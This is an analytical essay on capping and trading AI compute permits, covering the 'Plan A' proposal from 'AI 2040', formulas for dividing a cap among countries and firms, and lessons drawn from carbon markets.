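The most detailed proposal for national compute quotas is Plan A, the proposal for tradable compute permits mentioned in the first section. Thomas Larsen and five colleagues set it out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* tells a story about how governments might delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. AI Futures Project recommends the policies in the story and presents their effects as predictions of what would happen if governments adopted them.

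In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, explains how they would track compute. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, use customer records to find existing ones, and move those to data centres that both sides could inspect. The post estimates that this would account for about 98.5% of existing chips.

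The countries in the deal would also let production of compute and robots at most quadruple each year, and each country would have a national cap. In 2032 the American caps would be 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The growth limit is loose, since a stock of 20 million chips that quadrupled every year would pass 5 billion in four years.

Demand would be higher still, so permits would be scarce. The government would sell them to the highest bidder and pay the revenue to its citizens as a dividend. In the story, a robot permit costs around $200,000. If the US government sold permits for all 80 million robots at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of roughly 350 million Americans. This is close to the $45,000 dividend in one account of the plan for 2032. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million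 in 2035, after adjusting for very large falls in prices.

All these sums depend on the authors' forecasts of economic growth, which are far outside historical experience. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, report forecasts that the economy would grow by about 85% in 2032–33 and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036–37. If growth were much slower, permits would be worth much less. The design itself is familiar, with a cap, an auction and a rebate to households.

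Each country would regulate its own companies, and every other country could check what those companies were doing. A government could therefore decide how to divide its national cap, much as EU members did under their national plans before 2013. Unlike those governments, it could not raise the total by allocating quotas generously.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's picture of world leaders setting aside self-interest to a fairy tale. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed a faster step, limiting the share of compute that AI companies spend on making models more capable. They think it would gain about a year, which they would use to set up Plan A or a stricter pause.

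### No obvious point of agreement

One reviewer of Plan A expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, because he sees no formula that both China and the United States would naturally settle on. China has more robots, so the United States would object to caps based on existing numbers. China would object to caps based on population, because they would shrink its lead.

Current figures suggest that the dispute over robots might be smaller than the one over compute. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China had about 2 million of the world's 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, about five times as many as the United States. China also has about four times as many people. A robot cap would therefore give China about five times the American share if divided by existing stock and about four times if divided by population, and the United States would dislike both.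 A compute cap would give the United States five times China's share if divided by existing stock, but would give China four times the American share if divided by population.

If these figures still held when the talks began, combining the two caps might make a deal easier, because dividing them according to existing stock would keep each country ahead in the technology where it already leads. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement to avoid delay, but that would also take away something the two sides could trade. The benefit of combining the caps is an inference from two ratios, and governments might not regard a lead in factory robots as a fair exchange for a lead in AI.

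### One cap divided four ways

The following table is an illustration and does not come from any proposal. It divides a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, in millions, using four formulas:

| | Existing compute | Population | GDP | Equal share per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.0 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| China | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| EU | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| India | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
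| Rest of the world | 0.8 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 16.9 |

The first column uses the spring 2025 shares by location, with an assumed 1% for India. Population and GDP are rough figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates. The last column divides the cap equally among the 193 UN members, so the EU gets 27 of the 193 shares.

China gets between 3.0 and 3.4 million permits under each of the first three formulas, so its dispute with the United States would be over the American share. If permits were allocated by population instead of existing compute, the United States would lose 14.2 million. China would get only 0.4 million of those, and most would go to India and the rest of the world. If Chinese negotiators cared mainly about the balance with the United States, they might argue for population shares anyway, and many poorer countries would support them.

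The shares also depend on how GDP is measured. If the treaty adjusted GDP for differences in living costs, China's share would rise to about 20% of the cap and the American share would fall to about 15%.

A compromise could allocate by both existing compute and population. Equal weights would give the United States 7.9 million, China 3.2 million, India 1.9 million, the EU 1.1 million and the rest 5.9 million. The weight on population could then rise each year, as some campaigners once proposed for carbon emissions. China would overtake the United States when the weight on existing compute fell below about 18%, so the United States would probably resist any schedule that went that far.

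If the cap were growing, as in Plan A, governments could also leave existing stocks alone and divide only the growth. Suppose the cap rose from 20 million to 80 million in a year and the 60 million new permits followed population:

| | Before | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.0 | 17.5 | 22% |
| China | 3.0 | 13.3 | 17% |
| EU | 1.0 | 4.3 | 5% |
| India | 0.2 | 10.9 | 14% |
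| Rest of the world | 0.8 | 34.0 | 43% |

No country would have to switch off a chip, but the American share would fall from 75% to 22% in one year. Carbon negotiators never had this option for long, because carbon caps have to shrink. The faster a compute cap grew, the less each country's share would depend on its baseline.

### Trade between rivals

If states could trade permits, the choice of formula would determine who paid whom, but chips might end up in much the same places whichever formula was used. Suppose a permit to run one H100-equivalent for a year cost $5,000. Under the population formula, the United States would have to spend $71 billion a year, or about 0.2% of its GDP, on 14.2 million permits to keep its present compute. India could sell 3.4 million permits for $17 billion, about 0.4% of its GDP.

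Letting countries trade permits freely would be efficient for carbon, but it is much less likely to work for compute, because governments value their share for reasons the permit price doesn't reflect. A tonne of Russian CO2 does the same harm as a tonne of American CO2, but the United States would care if China bought India's compute permits. Governments would probably ban sales to certain buyers or limit how much any country could hold. Those restrictions would make the initial division matter more, because a country that received too few permits might not be able to buy the rest.

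Kyoto also suggests that a country with a large surplus cannot count on selling it. Russia held billions of permits that other governments were embarrassed to buy. Buyers of compute permits might have similar doubts if a country received its surplus only because of its population and had no chips to switch off.

### Keeping a state with a small share inside

If permits were divided by existing compute, India and the rest of the world would get 5% of them, despite having 73% of the world's people. Some of these countries might prefer to stay out of the agreement and host data centres for firms that wanted to avoid the cap. A single large data centre outside the agreement could lead the main parties to abandon their own limits. No compute treaty has tested a way to prevent this, so the arguments below are inferences from other treaties and from proposals.

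The main parties could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. Because very few companies make advanced chips, a country that left could not replace its chips as they wore out or became obsolete. This threat would work only while all the suppliers took part. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have small shares of the world's compute, but the cap would be hard to enforce without their factories and machines. Their position would be like Russia's in 2004, and they could ask for more than any of the four formulas gives them.

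Countries without such leverage would need to gain something from membership. In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, other countries accept the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates. They would be observers with little voting power, and the post calls including them a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI. That may underrate the countries that make chips. The offer would also depend on a promise to share future wealth that no one could force the two main powers to keep. The Montreal fund was more convincing because poorer countries had half the seats on its committee.

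How the parties settled disputes would also matter. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what governments may do with compute. In its example, the Chinese and American presidents argue over a new training method until China agrees to ban it, and in general most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", decide what is unsafe. The two powers could also destroy each other's data centres if the deal collapsed, so each would want to know how they would settle smaller disagreements first. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had considered a more formal structure and would welcome a better one, but that openness and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the status quo.

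The objection is stronger for small states. China and the United States could threaten each other, but a country with 0.1 million permits could not threaten either of them and would have no effective vote. A rule that changed quotas only by a published formula would protect such a country better than bargaining.

The terms for leaving also affect whether a country joins. Canada accepted a Kyoto target of 6% below its 1990 emissions, but its emissions rose well above that level. In December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, and its government claimed that staying would cost about C$14 billion. Withdrawal required only a year's notice, so Canada could leave before anyone could hold it to the target.

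Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of eight other sets of arms and environmental agreements set conditions for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly dealt with withdrawal by individual countries. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement limiting the compute used to train AI, because the fastest construction of a very large data centre so far took about four months. A country outside the agreement might suddenly obtain enough chips to match the leaders, and the members would need to be able to respond in time.

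Four months is short for a treaty's notice period, since 72% of a sample of 86 treaties had longer ones. Japan had to give two years' notice under the naval treaty, which gave the other powers time to plan. Long notice makes a cap more stable once it exists, but a government that distrusts its rivals may refuse to sign without a quick way out. Under a quota, a country could stop selling or honouring permits during its notice period, so the treaty would need rules for permits that foreigners had already bought.

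Finke assumes that no country could physically switch off another's AI development, and expects a damaged reputation to be the main consequence of breaking the agreement. This would do the most harm to countries that depended on trade with the other members. He also suggests a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed period would suit quotas because it would give a country with a small share a date on which it could ask for more. The country might still leave, as Japan left the naval treaty when its fixed first term ended at the close of 1936.

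If the new shares depended on recent compute, each renewal could also restart the race to raise baselines. Governments would find it harder to inflate their shares if increases depended on population or GDP, which they cannot easily raise in a few years.

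## Dividing a compute cap among firms

A state that received a share of a worldwide compute cap would have to divide it among companies. Three proposals published in 2026 contain rules for this. One makes riskier companies use more permits, one gives out free permits by formula, and one fixes how each company may use the compute it already has.

### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Christoph proposed that governments cap the compute companies use for "high-stakes" training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by their size and other signs of what the model might be able to do. Companies would need tradable permits for the compute.

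The number of permits a company needed would also depend on a risk multiplier, which independent evaluators would help to set. Suppose a run uses 10 units of compute and a permit costs $500 million. A company with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 needs 8 permits, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 needs 15. The seven extra permits are worth $3.5 billion, so the second company has a strong financial reason to improve its safeguards. Christoph would enforce the rules with random audits and escalating penalties. He would spend auction revenue on auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them, but he sets no rule for how many permits to auction.

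The multiplier makes the cap on compute less firm. If every company earned a multiplier of 0.8, 100 permits would cover 125 units of compute. The regulator could cancel the increase by issuing fewer permits. Each company would still gain from having a lower multiplier than its rivals, but companies as a group would gain nothing by becoming safer.

The evaluators would also come under heavy pressure, because a company that uses 40 units would save 4 permits, or $2 billion, if its multiplier were cut by 0.1. Christoph compares the idea with bank regulation, where banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and accepts that it brings similar problems of measurement and gaming. He also expects some companies to split a large run into pieces below the threshold.

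### Free permits for running models

Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi think a cap on all compute would harm research. In *AI Cap-and-Trade* they would limit only inference, the running of finished models for customers. A company's free permits would be:

output × benchmark × assistance factor

This formula resembles the one the EU uses for factories, but output is the number of FLOP a company uses, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor would normally be 1, but a regulator could raise it for companies that might move abroad or lower it for those that have broken the rules.

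Suppose two companies each use 100 units of compute, and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of compute. Both get 100 permits, each covering one unit of power. If one company needs 0.8 units of power per unit of compute, it has 20 permits to sell. If the other needs 1.25, it has to buy 25.

Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares, arguing that a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as OpenAI, would have to turn customers away if it received no more permits than a start-up. However, the company could buy permits from the start-up, so it would have to spend more but might not have to turn customers away.

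Their way of measuring output creates a bigger problem. They praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for matching leading models with much less compute, yet their formula does little to reward better software. If a company learned to answer each question with half the FLOP, it would need half as many permits, but it would also receive half as many once the regulator updated its output. The formula does reward chips that use less power, which favours companies that can afford the newest ones. A benchmark per answer would reward both better software and more efficient chips, but answers vary far more than tonnes of clinker do.

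Because permits rise with output, the formula also sets no fixed limit on total compute. This would matter more to a government trying to slow AI development than it does to Bornstein and Bedi, who mainly want to save energy and help smaller companies.

They do prove that companies would use less compute under their scheme. In their model, a company's performance improves as it uses more FLOP, *x*, but each extra FLOP helps less than the one before. A positive number *k* sets how quickly performance improves. Each FLOP costs *a* to run, and a permit for it costs *b*. The company does best by using:

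*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

Without permits, *b* is zero and *x* is larger. If *k* is 1 and a permit for one FLOP costs as much as running it, the company cuts its use by 29%. But the proof assumes that the number of free permits is fixed, while under the formula it depends on how much the company uses. If each FLOP the company uses this year later brings it free permits worth 90% of what that FLOP's permit cost, the same calculation gives a cut of about 5%.

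### Fixed shares of each company's compute

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, includes a limit that needs no permits. Each leading company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its own compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for developing more capable models.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. If a company used this compute to improve its own models, its competitors could copy the work. Auditors with the same access as trusted employees would check how each company used the rest of its compute. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on customers' data, since they could otherwise pass off development work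 as a service to customers.

Suppose each developer may use up to 5% of its compute for new models. If the largest has 50 units and a small one has 5, they could use 2.5 and 0.25 units, so the largest would still have ten times as much. Fixed shares would therefore tend to preserve the existing ranking, much as grandfathering does. A small company could still move up by adding chips faster than its rivals, but it could not buy the right to exceed 5%, even if it had a better use for compute.

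AI Futures Project points out that a government could not use a rule like this to punish a company it disliked, because the rule applies equally to every leading company. Risk assessments are easier to abuse because they depend on somebody's judgement, and the same objection applies to Christoph's multiplier.

The November proposal by Larsen and Dean is simpler because it limits only the share of compute used for capabilities, and their example sets the limit at 15%. In their illustration, an unrestricted company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities and only 19% for customers.

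Limiting the share of its compute that a company uses for capabilities does not limit the total amount. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a company growing at that rate cut its capabilities share from 64% to 15%, it would regain its original amount of capabilities compute in about 15 months, though it would still have less than a quarter of what it would have had without the limit.

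### Five companies and 100 permits

None of the proposals shows what a fixed cap would mean for particular companies. Suppose a government caps compute at 100 units a year. Companies A to D used all 100 units in the past, and company E is new. If all five trade freely, they end up using 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 units, whoever receives the permits first. This table shows what each company has to buy or can sell under four rules:

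| | Past use | Use after trade | All by history | 80% by history, 20% auctioned | Equal shares | All auctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | sells 10 | no trade | buys 20 | buys 40 |
| B | 30 | 25 | sells 5 | buys 1 | buys 5 | buys 25 |
| C | 15 | 15 | no trade | buys 3 | sells 5 | buys 15 |
| D | 5 | 10 | buys 5 | buys 6 | sells 10 | buys 10 |
| E | 0 | 10 | buys 10 | buys 10 | sells 10 | buys 10 |

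At $500 million a permit, A earns $5 billion if the government allocates by history and pays $20 billion if it auctions all the permits. The government raises nothing if it allocates by history or in equal shares, $10 billion from the partial auction and $50 billion from the full one.

The entrant, E, pays $5 billion under every rule except equal shares. An auction does not make E's permits cheaper, but it stops A from receiving $25 billion worth of permits free, which leaves A less money for chips and staff. D is small and growing, but unlike E it pays more under a full auction ($5 billion) than under history ($2.5 billion). Small established companies may therefore join large ones in lobbying for free permits.

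D and E do best under equal shares, but the size of each share depends on what counts as a company. If A split itself into three subsidiaries, there would be seven applicants, and A's subsidiaries would together receive 43 permits instead of 20. To prevent this, the regulator would need to treat companies with a common owner as one applicant, as the north-eastern US states do in their carbon auctions.

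### If the largest company will not sell

Suppose the government allocates all the permits by history and A keeps its 10 spare ones. D and E want to buy 15 permits, but only B's 5 are for sale. D already has 5, so the two companies end up with 10 units between them instead of 20.

If A leaves the 10 permits unused, it gives up $5 billion. If it uses them for extra work worth an average of $400 million a unit, it gives up only $1 billion. A would accept that loss if it expected to gain more than $1 billion from holding back D and E. A power company has little reason to do the same, because one competitor among thousands hardly affects its sales.

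The example overstates A's power in one respect. As D and E compete for B's 5 permits, the price rises, giving B and C a reason to use less and sell more. At the higher price, A also gives up more money by refusing to sell.

A would find it harder to exclude its rivals under the other rules. If 20% of the permits are auctioned, A's free permits equal the 40 it wants, so it has none to withhold and would have to outbid the others for more. If each company could buy at most 25% of the auctioned permits, as in the north-eastern states, A could buy only 5 of the 20, leaving the other four companies 5 short in total. Under equal shares, D and E each start with 20 permits, twice as many as they want, so A cannot shut them out.

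If the government auctions all the permits, the purchase limit is harder to set. With a 25% limit, A could buy only 25 permits and would need another 15 from rivals that might refuse to sell. With a 50% limit, it could buy 10 more than it would otherwise want and leave its rivals short. The best limit in this example is 40%, but the regulator would not know that in advance.

Consignment would also help. If the government gave out permits based on past use but made companies consign them all to auction, a 40% limit would leave at least 60 of the 100 permits for companies other than A, and A would still receive the auction money for its 50. A reserve for entrants would protect E, but not an established company like D. Anonymous trading would stop A from selling to some rivals while refusing others.

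### What to count as past use

A regulator that allocates any permits based on a company's history has to choose what to measure. The main candidates are the chips the company owns, the FLOP it has used and the money it has spent on compute.

Chips are the easiest to count, but their owners are often not the companies that develop AI. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A researcher at Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide.

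If permits were allocated by chip ownership, OpenAI and Anthropic would receive few and would have to get the rest from cloud companies, some of which compete with them. Google would receive permits for its whole fleet, although its AI laboratory DeepMind probably uses slightly under half of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that xAI, before SpaceX bought it, was the only major AI-only company that owned most of its compute. It would therefore have done unusually well.

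Companies could raise this baseline by buying chips early or keeping old ones they would otherwise scrap. A company can keep using its extra chips afterwards, while a power station can't reuse the extra coal it burns, so raising the baseline costs the company less. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip supply is already tight and worries that rising costs will price out researchers. In the short run, a race to buy chips would probably move them from small buyers to large ones and increase prices more than supply.

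Allocating free permits by the number of chips owned gives owners a reason to declare their chips, including any the authorities did not know about, and inspectors can visit and count them. Nobody has tried this, but it could help locate some of the chips whose owners are unknown, an advantage that carbon regulators did not need.

FLOP used is the closest equivalent to past emissions, and allocating by it would give permits to the companies that do the computing. Companies could raise their totals by running pointless work on idle chips. At about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an idle chip for a year costs roughly $900 in electricity. If that earned a permit worth $5,000 a year, the price assumed for trade between states, the company would recover more than five times its electricity cost in the scheme's first year. Larsen and Dean put idle compute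 at 7% in their illustration, and some of that is spare or broken equipment, so most companies would have limited room to do this.

Using FLOP also requires good records. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log each job's chip type, chip-hours and purpose, convert the hours to a common unit, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked them. They think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For A, which used 50 units in the past, a 6% error is 3 units, more than half of D's total past use.

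The purpose of each job matters if the cap covers only some kinds of work, such as training. A company would want to label as much of its work as possible as training before the cap, to earn permits, and as little as possible afterwards. Using the same definitions in both periods would not remove these incentives, but it would let auditors compare the labels and ask why a company's training had suddenly shrunk.

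A regulator could allocate permits by past spending on compute, which is recorded in a company's accounts and covers both owned and rented chips. But a company that pays twice as much for the same compute would receive twice as many permits. Companies could also raise their spending by paying in advance, or by agreeing to a high price with a supplier that returns the money as an investment. Google could set the price its own laboratory pays for compute.

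FLOP used is the best baseline of the three, and a regulator could estimate it from chip-hours. Cloud companies already measure and bill for chip-hours, as Christoph points out, so each rented hour appears in the records of both supplier and customer. Companies that run their own data centres have no outside supplier to confirm their figures, but inspectors can check those figures against power bills and chip purchases.

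How chips are converted to a common unit can shift more permits between firms than cheating does. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It has also built an index of how many requests a chip could serve at once when running AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year by maximum speed and 4.6-fold by the index.

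Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips made up 50% of the stock by maximum speed and 73% by the index, so a company that owned all of them would get a much larger share of the cap under the index. The index is not obviously fairer, because when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, one of the newest chips handled only about half the calculated load. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* adds that the same chips can do very different amounts of work depending on the software and network around them. A regulator should therefore fix the conversion rates before companies know which chips will earn them the largest shares.

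### Years that go out of date

Basing quotas on past years keeps firms from increasing their compute use just to get a larger quota, but those years go out of date very quickly. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, total capacity three years ago was about 3% of what it is now. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

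Companies also grow at different rates. You estimates that OpenAI is growing threefold a year and Anthropic fourfold. If two companies started level and grew at these rates, the faster one would have 64% of their combined total after two years, but a baseline from the starting year would give each of them half. A more recent baseline would be more accurate, but companies would have had more time to inflate it. The most practical compromise is probably to use the last full year before the government announces the scheme, and to base only part of the allocation on historical use.

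### Where compute differs from carbon

Unlike a tonne of CO2, compute does no harm by itself. The same amount could train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* still describes compute thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify models that need closer scrutiny. That supports using compute to decide what to inspect more strongly than it supports treating every unit as equally risky, as a simple permit market does.

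The size of a single training run may matter as much as total compute use. Ten companies with 10 units each might be unable to train a model that one company could train with 100, though both cases use the same number of permits. Keep the Future Human, an essay calling for limits on advanced AI, proposes capping both the computation used for any one neural network and the rate of computation. A government worried mainly about the most powerful models would need a per-model cap alongside its quota, because trade could otherwise let one company buy enough permits for a very large run.

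The market would also have very few participants. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs. On the concentration measure used by the monitor of the north-eastern carbon market, the five invented companies score 2,650 after trade, while the buyers at that market's June 2026 auction score 523. The carbon studies that support the independence property therefore provide little evidence about a market like this one.

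Rivals that trade permits regularly could also collude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that AI companies can cooperate on safety. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear that the exemption would strengthen the largest firms. Letting those firms decide among themselves who could buy compute would raise the same concern.

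Trade could concentrate AI development even if nobody colluded. The example assumed that A would sell to smaller rivals, but if A could earn more from each unit than they could, it would buy their permits instead. Equal shares would then give D and E money from selling permits but would not keep them in the market for leading models. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* similarly argues that auctioning compute permits and sharing out the revenue works like a tax on capital, which spreads the money but leaves ownership with a few.

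A limit on how many permits one company may hold would address concentration more directly, though it would leave some compute in less productive hands. Plan A relies partly on making companies publish their research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A predicts that about ten companies will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. The post is less optimistic, partly because a government could adopt the rules that concentrate power and drop those that spread it.

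Efficiency also changes much faster than in heavy industry. The EU lowers its industrial benchmarks by at most 2.5% a year, while the price of chips per FLOP falls 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules tied to training compute can quickly go out of date, because AI systems increasingly get their abilities from the software around a model and from the compute that runs it. If a compute regulator reviewed its benchmarks every five years, as the EU does, they would be wrong for most of that time.

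AI developers might also relocate more easily than steel companies, which have to build a new plant to leave. A developer can rent a data centre abroad and keep its staff where they are. Bornstein and Bedi recommend free permits partly to prevent "AI leakage", their term for developers relocating to avoid the cost. But free permits with no conditions would not stop a developer from leaving, because it could sell them and rent abroad anyway. The cap would also have to cover the compute that a country's companies use abroad.

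### Which lessons from carbon still hold

The clearest lesson comes from the EU's first-phase price collapse, which showed the need to collect verified data before allocating permits. Compute regulators would start with even less verified data than EU governments had. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending to estimate who owns Nvidia's chips. These estimates are reasonable for research but too uncertain for dividing permits worth billions of dollars.

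Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI development short of switching off the chips needs verified records of how companies use their compute. Auditors would have to confirm that the work they can see matches the company's account and that the company has no compute elsewhere. These records would also supply the baseline for dividing a cap, so companies that expected a cap might inflate them.

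The formula from Bornstein and Bedi shows that the effects of updating also carry over to compute, because they follow from arithmetic and not from anything particular to carbon.

Free permits would probably bring windfall profits as well, but how companies earned them would depend on what the cap covered. If it covered inference, each answer would use up permits that the company could have sold, so companies would tend to charge customers for the permits, as power stations did. If it covered only training, answering questions would use no permits, and prices would rise mainly because fewer companies could train competing models.

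A company that already had a strong model might gain the most from a cap on training. Like the nuclear plant in the electricity example, it would need no permits, so an auction would not recover its gain. Nobody has estimated the size of this gain.

Free permits would also be hard to withdraw once companies had them. In Europe, industry won extensions of free allocation even though the permits' value was spread across thousands of plants. Five AI companies could organise more easily, and each would have more to lose. Auctioning from the start would avoid having to withdraw free permits, but an auction with only five likely bidders might set a poor price. Prices were unstable even in the Massachusetts carbon auctions, which drew about twice as many bidders.
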